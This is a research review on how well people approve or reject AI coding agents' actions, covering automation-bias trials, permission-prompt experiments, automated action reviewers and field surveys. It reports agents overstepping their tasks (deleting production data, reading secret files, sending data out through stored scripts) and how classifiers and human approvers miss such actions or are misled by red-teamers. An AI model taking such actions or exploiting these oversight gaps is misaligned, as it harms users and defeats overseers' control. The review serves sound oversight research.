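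A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a change to what doctors saw on screen. It involved 72 doctors, who needed at least 10 hours of structured training on language models to take part, according to DecenTrialz's listing of the trial. Everyone assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The researchers calculated these ratings by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families.

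The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Both groups had AI training, so the difference reflects the cues and suggests that a better screen can help people who have already taken a course, though the benefit could be small. The doctors saw both cues together, so the trial does not show which one helped. The traffic light depends on the other models detecting the error. If they all made the same mistake about the billing deletion, a green light would make a wrong approval more likely.

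### Military education and professional experience

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was correct.

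In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets followed wrong AI advice (a wrong acceptance, in the terms used for approvers) in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both groups failed to follow correct advice (a wrong refusal) in about 45% of trials, so the cadets did not do better by ignoring the AI more often.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, but it also selects its students, so the comparison was not randomised. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widespread. The cadets were also better at the task itself, with 77% correct in the practice rounds compared with 52% for the public, and people who can recognise an aircraft need advice less.

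The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI. Their model predicted that cadets would follow wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. A person's background in AI, which included their score on two quiz questions, did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. This is slight evidence against the idea that general knowledge of AI protects people, although two questions are a crude test.

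The study also bears on Zwaan and colleagues' objection, because the researchers varied whether the advice was said to come from an AI or a human. Members of the public changed their answers after 12.1% of AI recommendations and 11.1% of human ones. For cadets, the figures were 6.5% and 6.1%. These figures include both correct and incorrect advice, but they suggest that people in this task responded in much the same way to either source.

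Professional experience also appears to offer partial protection against machine errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists. Among very experienced ones, it fell from 82% to 46%, so they still got most of these cases wrong.

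Tutors had a smaller advantage in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared them with members of the public on decisions about teaching. When an AI label was wrong, tutors got the answer wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered quiz questions with AI assistance and found that a team's skill at answering did not predict how well it used the AI. One strong team ignored too much good advice, and a weak team accepted too much bad advice. An organisation that makes its best database engineer an approver therefore cannot assume that the engineer will judge an agent's requests equally well.

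### When people research an AI's answer

A natural remedy for over-reliance is to give people more time and tell them to investigate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tried this with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave their own view, read GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

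Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. Someone who found support for one minor claim in the AI's argument may have taken it as support for the conclusion. The pattern persisted in a second wave of the study, which paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer to 45 of the questions.

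Half the freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list did no better, getting 73% right compared with 74% for those without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would have led a non-expert in a useful direction. Ten more people did the research without an AI answer and also averaged 73%. The best two outscored everyone in the main study.

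These results complicate the EDPS's suggestion that operators should make their own decision before seeing the system's. The freelancers did so and still drifted towards wrong answers, probably because they knew too little for their first judgement to be much help. An approver who first counts the duplicate charges themselves has better grounds for their judgement.

Another experiment by Recchia and colleagues had a more encouraging result. In it, 192 people questioned an AI about four similar problems, one of which the AI had answered wrongly in an earlier test. Half of the people first read arguments that the AI had written for both possible answers. They were not significantly more accurate overall, but they did better on the problems that the AI had got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs a further test. The result suggests an exercise in which approvers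 try to write the best case for rejecting a request before they approve it.

Some designers go further and hide the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people who saw a model's top two answers with people who worked on smaller parts of each problem without seeing any answers. Seeing the answers helped a great deal when the model was right and hardly at all when it was wrong. People who worked on the parts did not show this imbalance, but they scored 25 points lower than those who saw the answers on problems the model got right, and not significantly better on problems it got wrong. The experiment does not show that hiding an agent's figures from approvers would help them catch more errors.

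### Learning the work with an AI's help

Approvers need to understand the systems that an agent acts on, and many will now learn about those systems with an AI at hand. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether using AI affects what people learn. InfoQ (2026) reports that the study recruited 52 mostly junior engineers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for handling several tasks at once. Everyone completed two coding tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant. A quiz then tested how well the engineers could find faults in code, read it and explain the underlying ideas.

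The engineers with AI help scored 17% lower on the quiz, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). They finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The quiz tested much the same skills that someone needs to check an agent's command, so an engineer who learned a database system this way might be less prepared to approve changes to it.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. InfoQ reports that engineers who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The engineers chose their own approach, so the better ones may have asked better questions. The Decoder reports that the group without AI ran into more errors while working, which apparently helped them understand the library. That would fit the Berlin experiments, in which people also learned from things going wrong.

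Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Most of the gain remained a week later. The benefit went mainly to people who asked the assistant for explanations. For those who had it write text for them, the advantage disappeared when they had to work alone. The same review cites trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI assistance improved immediate performance but harmed later performance without it, especially for people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Banning AI from an approver's training would therefore be a mistake. A trainee could ask an assistant why a deletion might affect linked tables, then write and check the query alone.

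### What approvers should practise

The experiments support practice on realistic requests, some of them wrong, more than lectures and warnings. The wrong requests should contain the kinds of error approvers will have to catch, because the students in Berlin did not apply what they had learned about one kind of failure to another. For the billing agent, these errors could include a command aimed at the production database instead of the staging copy, a condition that matches 72 rows too many, a backup that nobody can restore, and a deletion that violates a change freeze. Approvers who also watch the activity log need separate practice with harmful actions that the agent takes without asking.

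Trainees should learn the result of each decision promptly. In the simulator, a red light showed participants that a repair had failed. A trainer can do the same by running a wrongly approved command on a copy of the database and showing the trainee which customers lost legitimate charges. Sound requests should make up a good part of the exercise, so that trainees also learn when they have refused something harmless. In the Berlin experiments, most of the aid's diagnoses were correct, which is closer to normal work than a session in which half the requests are faulty.

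People can look at a reading without taking it in, so a trainer could sometimes stop the exercise and ask the trainee what the row count was and what it should have been. Manzey and colleagues used such questions to diagnose errors, but apparently nobody has tested whether asking them also prevents errors. The answers would at least distinguish a trainee who skipped the check, and may need a better routine, from one who ran it but didn't notice the result, and may need to write down the expected number before looking.

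It is not yet known how often the practice should be repeated. In the Berlin experiments, students kept checking for two hours after one false diagnosis, but no one followed them for longer. An approver might go months after training without seeing a harmful request.

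## Experiments in which people approve agent actions

A few experiments from 2025 and 2026 put people in charge of AI agents and counted how many bad actions or faulty results they let through. These tasks are closer to an approver's work than spacecraft simulators or medical cases are. Participants had little or no preparation, so the results mostly provide a baseline for training to improve on.

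### One dangerous command among routine ones

The largest controlled study appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is the company's coding agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

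The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) reviews each action in place of a person. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

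With so many testers, chance could move the overall figure by only about two points either way. The design also resembles real work in that the danger was rare and nobody had told the testers to look for it. In Hossain and colleagues' study, half the requests were malicious, and people with a conventional prompt caught 45% of them.

Still, the testers were not working on their own projects. An engineer who protects their own company's billing database has more to lose from a bad deletion and a better idea of what a normal command looks like. They would probably catch more than 13.6%, but the study didn't measure how much more. It also didn't compare any training, so it provides a baseline for untrained people but no estimate of how much a course would help.

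Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the experiment can measure how often the group noticed the danger but provides little evidence about any individual. The group result would be the same whether one tester in seven was reliably careful or every tester had a one-in-seven chance of noticing. An organisation would want to select approvers in the first case and train them in the second.

The decline over a session is also hard to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the decline may reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt.

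Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. Anthropic does not list the dangerous commands used, and a different selection might have changed both catch rates, but the 75-point gap is too large for such small choices to explain. It also gives no false-rejection rate for either the testers or the classifier in this experiment, which is the more serious omission.

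A browser game offers some evidence on false rejections. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers 409,000 decisions by players who approved or rejected a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The game warned them about threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. Players caught roughly two-thirds of the threats. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players rejected one harmless command, which clears out old build files, 45% of the time.

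These players chose to play, and the game's author does not consider it an academic study. But their catch rate was far higher than that of Anthropic's testers, and the warning and the frequency of threats probably explain some of the difference. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who decided on each action individually also caught more than Anthropic's testers, approving about 40% of the overreaching actions they saw.

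The game also shows which threats people overlook. Players missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands, but 35% of commands that went beyond the task, for example by reading files of passwords and keys. They did worst on "npm run analyze", which 65% approved. It runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, and the agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside address. Approvers therefore need to learn what familiar commands can trigger, as well as which commands look alarming.

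### Why running tests did not amount to checking

Anthropic's testers may not have looked at the prompt. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people who did look and often missed the problem anyway. All 36 participants had at least basic Python skills. In each of six tasks, an agent wrote a function directly into the participant's file. The participant could read it, edit it, try it on examples or question the agent before handing off the function. Participants were reviewing finished work rather than approving actions, but both require a person to decide whether the evidence is good enough to accept the agent's work.

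The code had to pass automated checks before handoff, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functions. Each participant received two correct solutions, two that visibly failed the checks, and two with a "silent defect", meaning wrong code that passed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

| What the code had to do | Silent defect | Defects fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
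|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Report the status of gym machines | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Uses the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
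| Merge duplicate tags | Separates tags that differ only in capital letters | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Total each member's bill | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

The share of defects fixed varied ninefold between tasks, but average confidence stayed between 3.83 and 4.50. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left a defect unresolved. An approver's confidence in a request is therefore weak evidence that the request is fine.

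Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully participants thought they had checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading the code, running their own examples or asking the agent questions. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. A company that logs its approvers' clicks is recording behavioural oversight.

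Participants usually did extra checks, but often didn't fix the defect. They went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined a risk that mattered for the task, and in 35 of those the checking produced evidence of the defect. Participants recognised the problem in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes.

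In the billing task, some tests could miss the error in the agent's code. The code ignored refunds, as it did cancelled charges, when it should have subtracted them from the total. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error, and testing a cancelled charge would give a correct answer. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero. To choose that test, a participant has to think about how the code might mishandle money before running anything.

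In five cases, participants produced the revealing evidence but did not recognise it, like the Berlin students who opened a reading without taking it in. Practice in choosing tests would not have helped these participants.

Programming skill seemed to matter. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though these figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is a reason to look for approvers who know the relevant field, such as databases, before looking for people who use agents every day, though even the advanced programmers left more than 40% of the defects unfixed.

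Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes versus 5.8). Some of that time presumably went on the repair, so a minimum review time might achieve less than the gap suggests. Ratings of thoroughness were more useful than ratings of confidence. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they caught. A supervisor might learn more by asking approvers whether they checked a request as carefully as usual than by asking whether they are sure.

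### The price of cautious rejection

People can also prevent harm without understanding it, by refusing whatever looks odd. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using web designs that manipulate users ("dark patterns"), such as a pre-ticked consent box. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone on imitation shopping, social media and video sites, and supervised eight more by watching recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

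People seemed to do better when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. They avoided the pre-ticked box 80% of the time when supervising and 33% when working alone. For a confusingly worded question, the figures were 82% and 45%. Tang and colleagues write that supervision reduced susceptibility in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows improvement in 10, no change in 4 and a decline in 2. In one of the tasks with a decline, the site made people think they had to register when they did not, and 25% of supervisors avoided this, compared with 40% of people working alone.

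Much of the supervisors' success may be due to the agent. When Operator ran without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five cases most resemble action approval, and supervisors' success rates on them ranged from 25% to 82%. Supervisors did better than people working alone on four of the five, but only about a dozen people supervised each task.

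Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement to caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They avoided the manipulation this way, often without identifying it, and the researchers generally counted this as a success. Because every site contained a manipulation, the researchers could not measure how often the same caution would have stopped a harmless task.

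The researchers did find other problems. Participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks where they supervised the agent, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several looked at nothing on the page except the product the agent had picked. One accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the site and realised they might be too small. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and 13 said they had to guess why it had made a choice.

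In the billing case, an approver who rejects the deletion because it looks unusual saves the 72 legitimate charges, at least for now. But the duplicates remain, and the engineer doesn't know what to correct. The agent may then propose the same faulty command with a more reassuring description. An approver who can name the problem gives the engineer something to fix, which is a good reason to have trainees explain each rejection.

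### Should a machine do the approving?

If a classifier catches 89% of dangerous commands and people catch 14%, an organisation might do better to let the classifier decide approvals and spend nothing on preparing people. This is the most serious objection to a readiness requirement, and it has support beyond Anthropic's study.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A separate agent reviews whether Codex may take an action outside its sandbox, a restricted area in which it can work freely. This reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overreached, for example by deleting data irreversibly, and approved about 99% of real requests. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval, but only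 three did with the automated reviewer.

Adding a person to a good machine does not reliably improve results. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on testing agents before deployment, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. For approvals, the effect depends largely on how the organisation combines their decisions. If both must approve an action, the person may wrongly reject good actions but cannot lower the share of bad ones caught. That share can fall if the person can overrule the machine's refusals.

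The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the software developer Simon Willison drew attention to this 11% when the results came out. How much it misses also depends on the cases tested. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of real overreaching actions in Anthropic's own tests, while wrongly blocking 0.4% of ordinary ones. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an outside test with deliberately ambiguous requests found that auto mode missed 81% of overreaching actions. OpenAI's red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, also misled the company's automated reviewer into approving some commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

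Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include the billing deletion. This advice shows that the company does not fully trust its classifier with such changes, but the experiment did not test whether people handle them any better. The earlier post quoted by Resilient Cyber refers to "careful human review", and the testers' results suggest that careful review is uncommon without some measure to produce it.

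Automation also leaves people with some approvals, probably the harder ones. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route but sometimes asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The user then has to judge requests from a session in which the classifier has repeatedly blocked actions. Users who approved those requests as readily as the testers approved dangerous commands would lose much of the classifier's protection. Such a system might require training fewer people, but their skill at judging requests would matter more.

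### What a trained approver would have to add

In Anthropic's data, testers blocked only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

This is less than one would expect if people and the classifier made unrelated mistakes. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it let through, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Some harmful commands were apparently hard for both to detect. An organisation therefore cannot assume that an approver's overall catch rate will hold for the cases a classifier misses.

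Training should aim at those cases. An approver who caught half of the 116 would have raised the combined rate to 94.5%. Practice on blatantly destructive commands would help little, since a good classifier already stops most of them. Exercises would be more useful if they were drawn from the classifier's misses in testing and updated whenever a new version changes what it misses.

The approver would also have to avoid blocking too many acceptable actions. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the classifier misses one of the ten. An approver who reviews every action the classifier allows, catches half of the harmful ones it misses and wrongly rejects 8% of acceptable ones would stop one extra harmful action in every 20,000 proposed, but would also block about 800 acceptable ones in every 10,000. If the same approver reviewed only the 100 actions that could change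 production data, they would wrongly block about eight, which might well be worth it.

For this reason, the case for trained approvers supports using them selectively. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly treats approving every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of steps, and calls for human decisions at defined points that depend on risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

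At those points, an approver is most likely to help by having information the machine lacks. The billing engineer may know that some customers buy the same product twice in a day, or that nobody has ever restored the backup. Part of this advantage may be temporary. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, tested auto mode with artificial attacks designed to find weaknesses. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A company could also give a classifier information about a change freeze. It would be harder to give it knowledge that nobody has written down, or to have it phone the accounts department to check something.

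*READY or Not* treats the reviewer's success rate as something to measure, or at least to state openly as an assumption, when an organisation evaluates an agent and its human reviewer together. Under this approach, a company that uses a human reviewer would have to show that the reviewer improves the result.

### Has anyone compared trained and untrained approvers?

No published experiment appears to compare trained with untrained approvers of agent actions, but a few similar studies suggest what such an experiment might show.

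In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed before they started the other three. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) before this feedback and 18 of 35 (51%) after it. They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but they aimed their checks at relevant risks more often (63% of cases, up from 50%) and recognised the defect more often (54%, up from 31%).

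Every participant received the feedback, however, so practice alone may have produced the gain. Suspicion may also have produced it, as one participant said that failing a task in the first round "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". That alertness might not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the Berlin students stayed careful for much longer, so how quickly alertness fades is very uncertain.

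Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, make a stronger claim for learning from experience. They had 303 people carry out everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents the researchers had secretly compromised. Among those who saw only a warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something wrong, and people with IT expertise did no better than others. An alert that interrupted the work raised the figure to 25%. The comparison between warnings is unreliable because the paper gives two incompatible sets of group sizes.

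Li and colleagues propose turning their platform into a "security flight simulator" for users. Their evidence is that, among people who noticed an attack under the two stronger warnings, over 90% said they would be more cautious in future, but nobody tested whether they were. The people who most needed the lesson, those who overlooked an attack despite these warnings, often came away trusting agents more, so a simulator would at least have to tell people which attacks they had missed.

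One experiment outside action approval includes an untrained group. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a lesson in AI literacy on students who were using a chatbot for a science task. Students who had taken the lesson accepted overly vague suggested questions 52% of the time, compared with 79% for those who had not. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question about twice as often. Teaching can evidently change how people use a chatbot, but a vague question is easier to recognise than a deletion that matches 72 rows too many, and students can ask again without consequence.

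Researchers could fill this gap by adapting Anthropic's design to test training. They would randomly assign half the testers to practise on faulty requests with immediate feedback, then give everyone the same session with one dangerous command. If about 14% of untrained testers again caught the command, around 140 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The researchers would also have to count the safe commands each group rejected. A second session some weeks later would show whether any effect lasts through a long run of harmless prompts.

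## What field studies and usage records show about approval at work

Approvers at work have their own projects, deadlines and habits, and they may receive thousands of requests from the same agent. Surveys, interviews and usage records cover these conditions better than most experiments. They cannot show what share of harmful requests approvers catch, because nobody planted known-bad requests or established which of the real ones were harmful. But they do help show whether an organisation could rely on its approvers' experience, job title or awareness of the risks instead of testing them.

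### What developers say they review

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They recruited the developers in August and September 2026 through LinkedIn posts, referrals and Prolific, a platform for paid research participants.

The final sample included about a third of the 583 submissions. Initial screening removed 122 for problems such as duplicate answers and failed attention checks. The next step removed another 251, all from the LinkedIn and referral channel, that were completed in under 13 minutes. Completion times in that channel seemed to form a fast group and a slow group, and a response that took about 13 minutes was equally likely to belong to either. A manual review of 38 suspicious responses then excluded seven, including one containing an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". This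 screening may have removed some people who just work fast, but the main results pointed the same way in both recruitment channels. The sample was not meant to represent all developers. About 64% of respondents lived in the United States, and half used agents every day.

Survey respondents reported how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. About 64% often did so for at least one type. The share for any single type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Many of the 64% were therefore lax about some actions but not others.

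Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Chance could easily explain this gap, so these figures give a company little reason to choose its approvers from among its best code reviewers.

Differences between the two tasks could explain this. A code reviewer looks at a finished change and can come back to it later, while an approver has to predict what a command will do, often in the middle of other work. The command's effect may also never appear in the code. In the billing case, a reviewer could read every line of the corrected payment program without learning that the agent was about to delete 72 legitimate charges.

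Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line lists of changes, were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. It may also be that conscientious people both inspect diffs and review actions closely. The researchers tested 76 combinations of reviewing habit and action type and found only six reliable links. In one of these, developers who consulted documentation were more likely to let an agent read sensitive files without close review.

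### Awareness of the risks

About 73% of respondents knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents. Of these, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. Developers of safety-critical systems (those whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm) also reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven action types.

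Wu and colleagues found that the odds of lax approval were 2.8 times as high among people who knew of incidents as among those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8), after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. This does not show that knowing about incidents makes people careless. The researchers asked all their questions at one time, so they cannot tell which came first. Someone who approves requests without reading them is more likely to cause an incident and so to know of one. Heavy users may also both hear more stories and face more requests, and the researchers did not measure workload or count the requests each person received.

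Self-reports are also hard to compare because people have different ideas of what counts as close review. A developer who has read about agents deleting databases may set a higher standard and more readily admit to falling short of it.

Another study shows how much the wording of a question can matter. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, about 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully.

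Even so, the survey by Wu and colleagues is evidence against treating awareness of incidents as proof of readiness. If awareness usually led to careful approval, developers who knew of incidents should have looked better than the others, unless another factor strongly offset the effect. Concern did not seem to help much either. About 62% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, but 80 comparisons showed no link between respondents' level of concern and the safeguards they used.

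Awareness may still help some people. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. A company has good reason to tell its approvers about the PocketOS deletion, but having heard the story is weak evidence that an approver is ready.

### Approval rates and standing rules

Usage records don't depend on what people choose to report. Anthropic says that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

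Users may be approving prompts carelessly, but the approval rate alone cannot show it. The same is true of the police officers who followed VioGén's recommendations 95% of the time. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful user would also approve. Telling careful users from careless ones would require knowing which requests were harmful.

Anthropic also compares prompts with plans. Claude Code can propose a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, so they are evidently willing to refuse the agent. The contrast with prompts fits Anthropic's view that people read plans more carefully. But plans may also contain more to object to than a single command does. There are usually several reasonable ways to do a job, and asking for another takes little effort, so a user who rejects a plan may want a different design and see no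 danger in the first one.

The approval rate also leaves out actions that never produce a prompt. Users can write standing rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In its breakdown, 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so the second kind of rule permits nearly as much as the first. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that bypasses all permission prompts.

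These settings can make an approver's skill irrelevant. Suppose the billing engineer would notice the 72 extra rows in an approval request. If the engineer had once allowed all Python commands to save time, the agent could delete the rows with a short Python script without a request appearing. To judge whether its approvers are ready, a company would need to look at their standing rules as well as their judgement. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

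Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by having a model grade the worst action in each of a set of sessions from May and June 2026. The set included only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An action counted as serious if it was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database.

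People were therefore letting through the kind of harm an approver is supposed to stop. The comparison between the two modes is less certain, because users chose their own mode. Some may have reserved manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise that mode's percentage even if they reviewed the work well. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the rates across all sessions are presumably far lower.

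### Experience with agents

Experienced users, who might seem the natural choice as approvers, supervise agents differently from beginners. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study Anthropic published in February 2026, in which new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. The rate rose from about 5% to 9%.

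Anthropic reads this as a gradual build-up of trust. In a passage in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company adds that manual approval was the default, so part of the change may come from people adjusting the product to suit a preference they already had. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with agents from the start than those who gave up.

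Experienced users may have shifted from approving each step to watching the work as a whole. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. When an agent is editing code on a private copy, watching could be a better use of time than answering prompts. Watching would not help with the billing deletion, which a database might complete before anyone could press stop.

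People who watch an agent may also be checking whether it has understood the task. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), while 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, a third of respondents said they had grown less careful about permission requests over time, and the true share may be higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests all looked alike. Yet 77% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests.

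Saving attention for the riskiest requests is sensible if people can recognise them. A risky command is easy to spot when it contains the word "delete", but not when it runs a stored script. Most players in scalex.dev's game approved a stored-script command that would have sent data outside the company.

None of these field studies measured whether experienced users catch more harmful actions than beginners. Experienced users may know better where to look, even if they look less often. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, experience with agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed. An approver's hours with an agent are therefore poor evidence of readiness, and the approver may have spent some of them learning to approve actions faster.

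### People with the same job title

Wu and colleagues also asked developers to rate how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing, documentation and planning, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). In a statistical model, differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in ratings, because some people gave higher ratings overall than others. Differences between activities accounted for 2.1%.

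Who was in charge predicted an agent's autonomy better than the type of work did, which matters when several people share approval duty. Some developers (12%) still supervised closely during testing, the activity that most often received high autonomy, and 13% let the agent work independently on planning, which received it least often.

Neither part accounted for the remaining 70.3% of the variation. Some of it is probably measurement error, and some reflects people who trust an agent with one activity more than another. The 11 activities were broad kinds of work that the researchers had not sorted by danger. For example, testing a toy program and testing a payment system would both count as testing. The small figure for activities therefore does not mean that developers ignore risk.

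Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Autonomy in documentation and research, however, had no clear link to lax approval.

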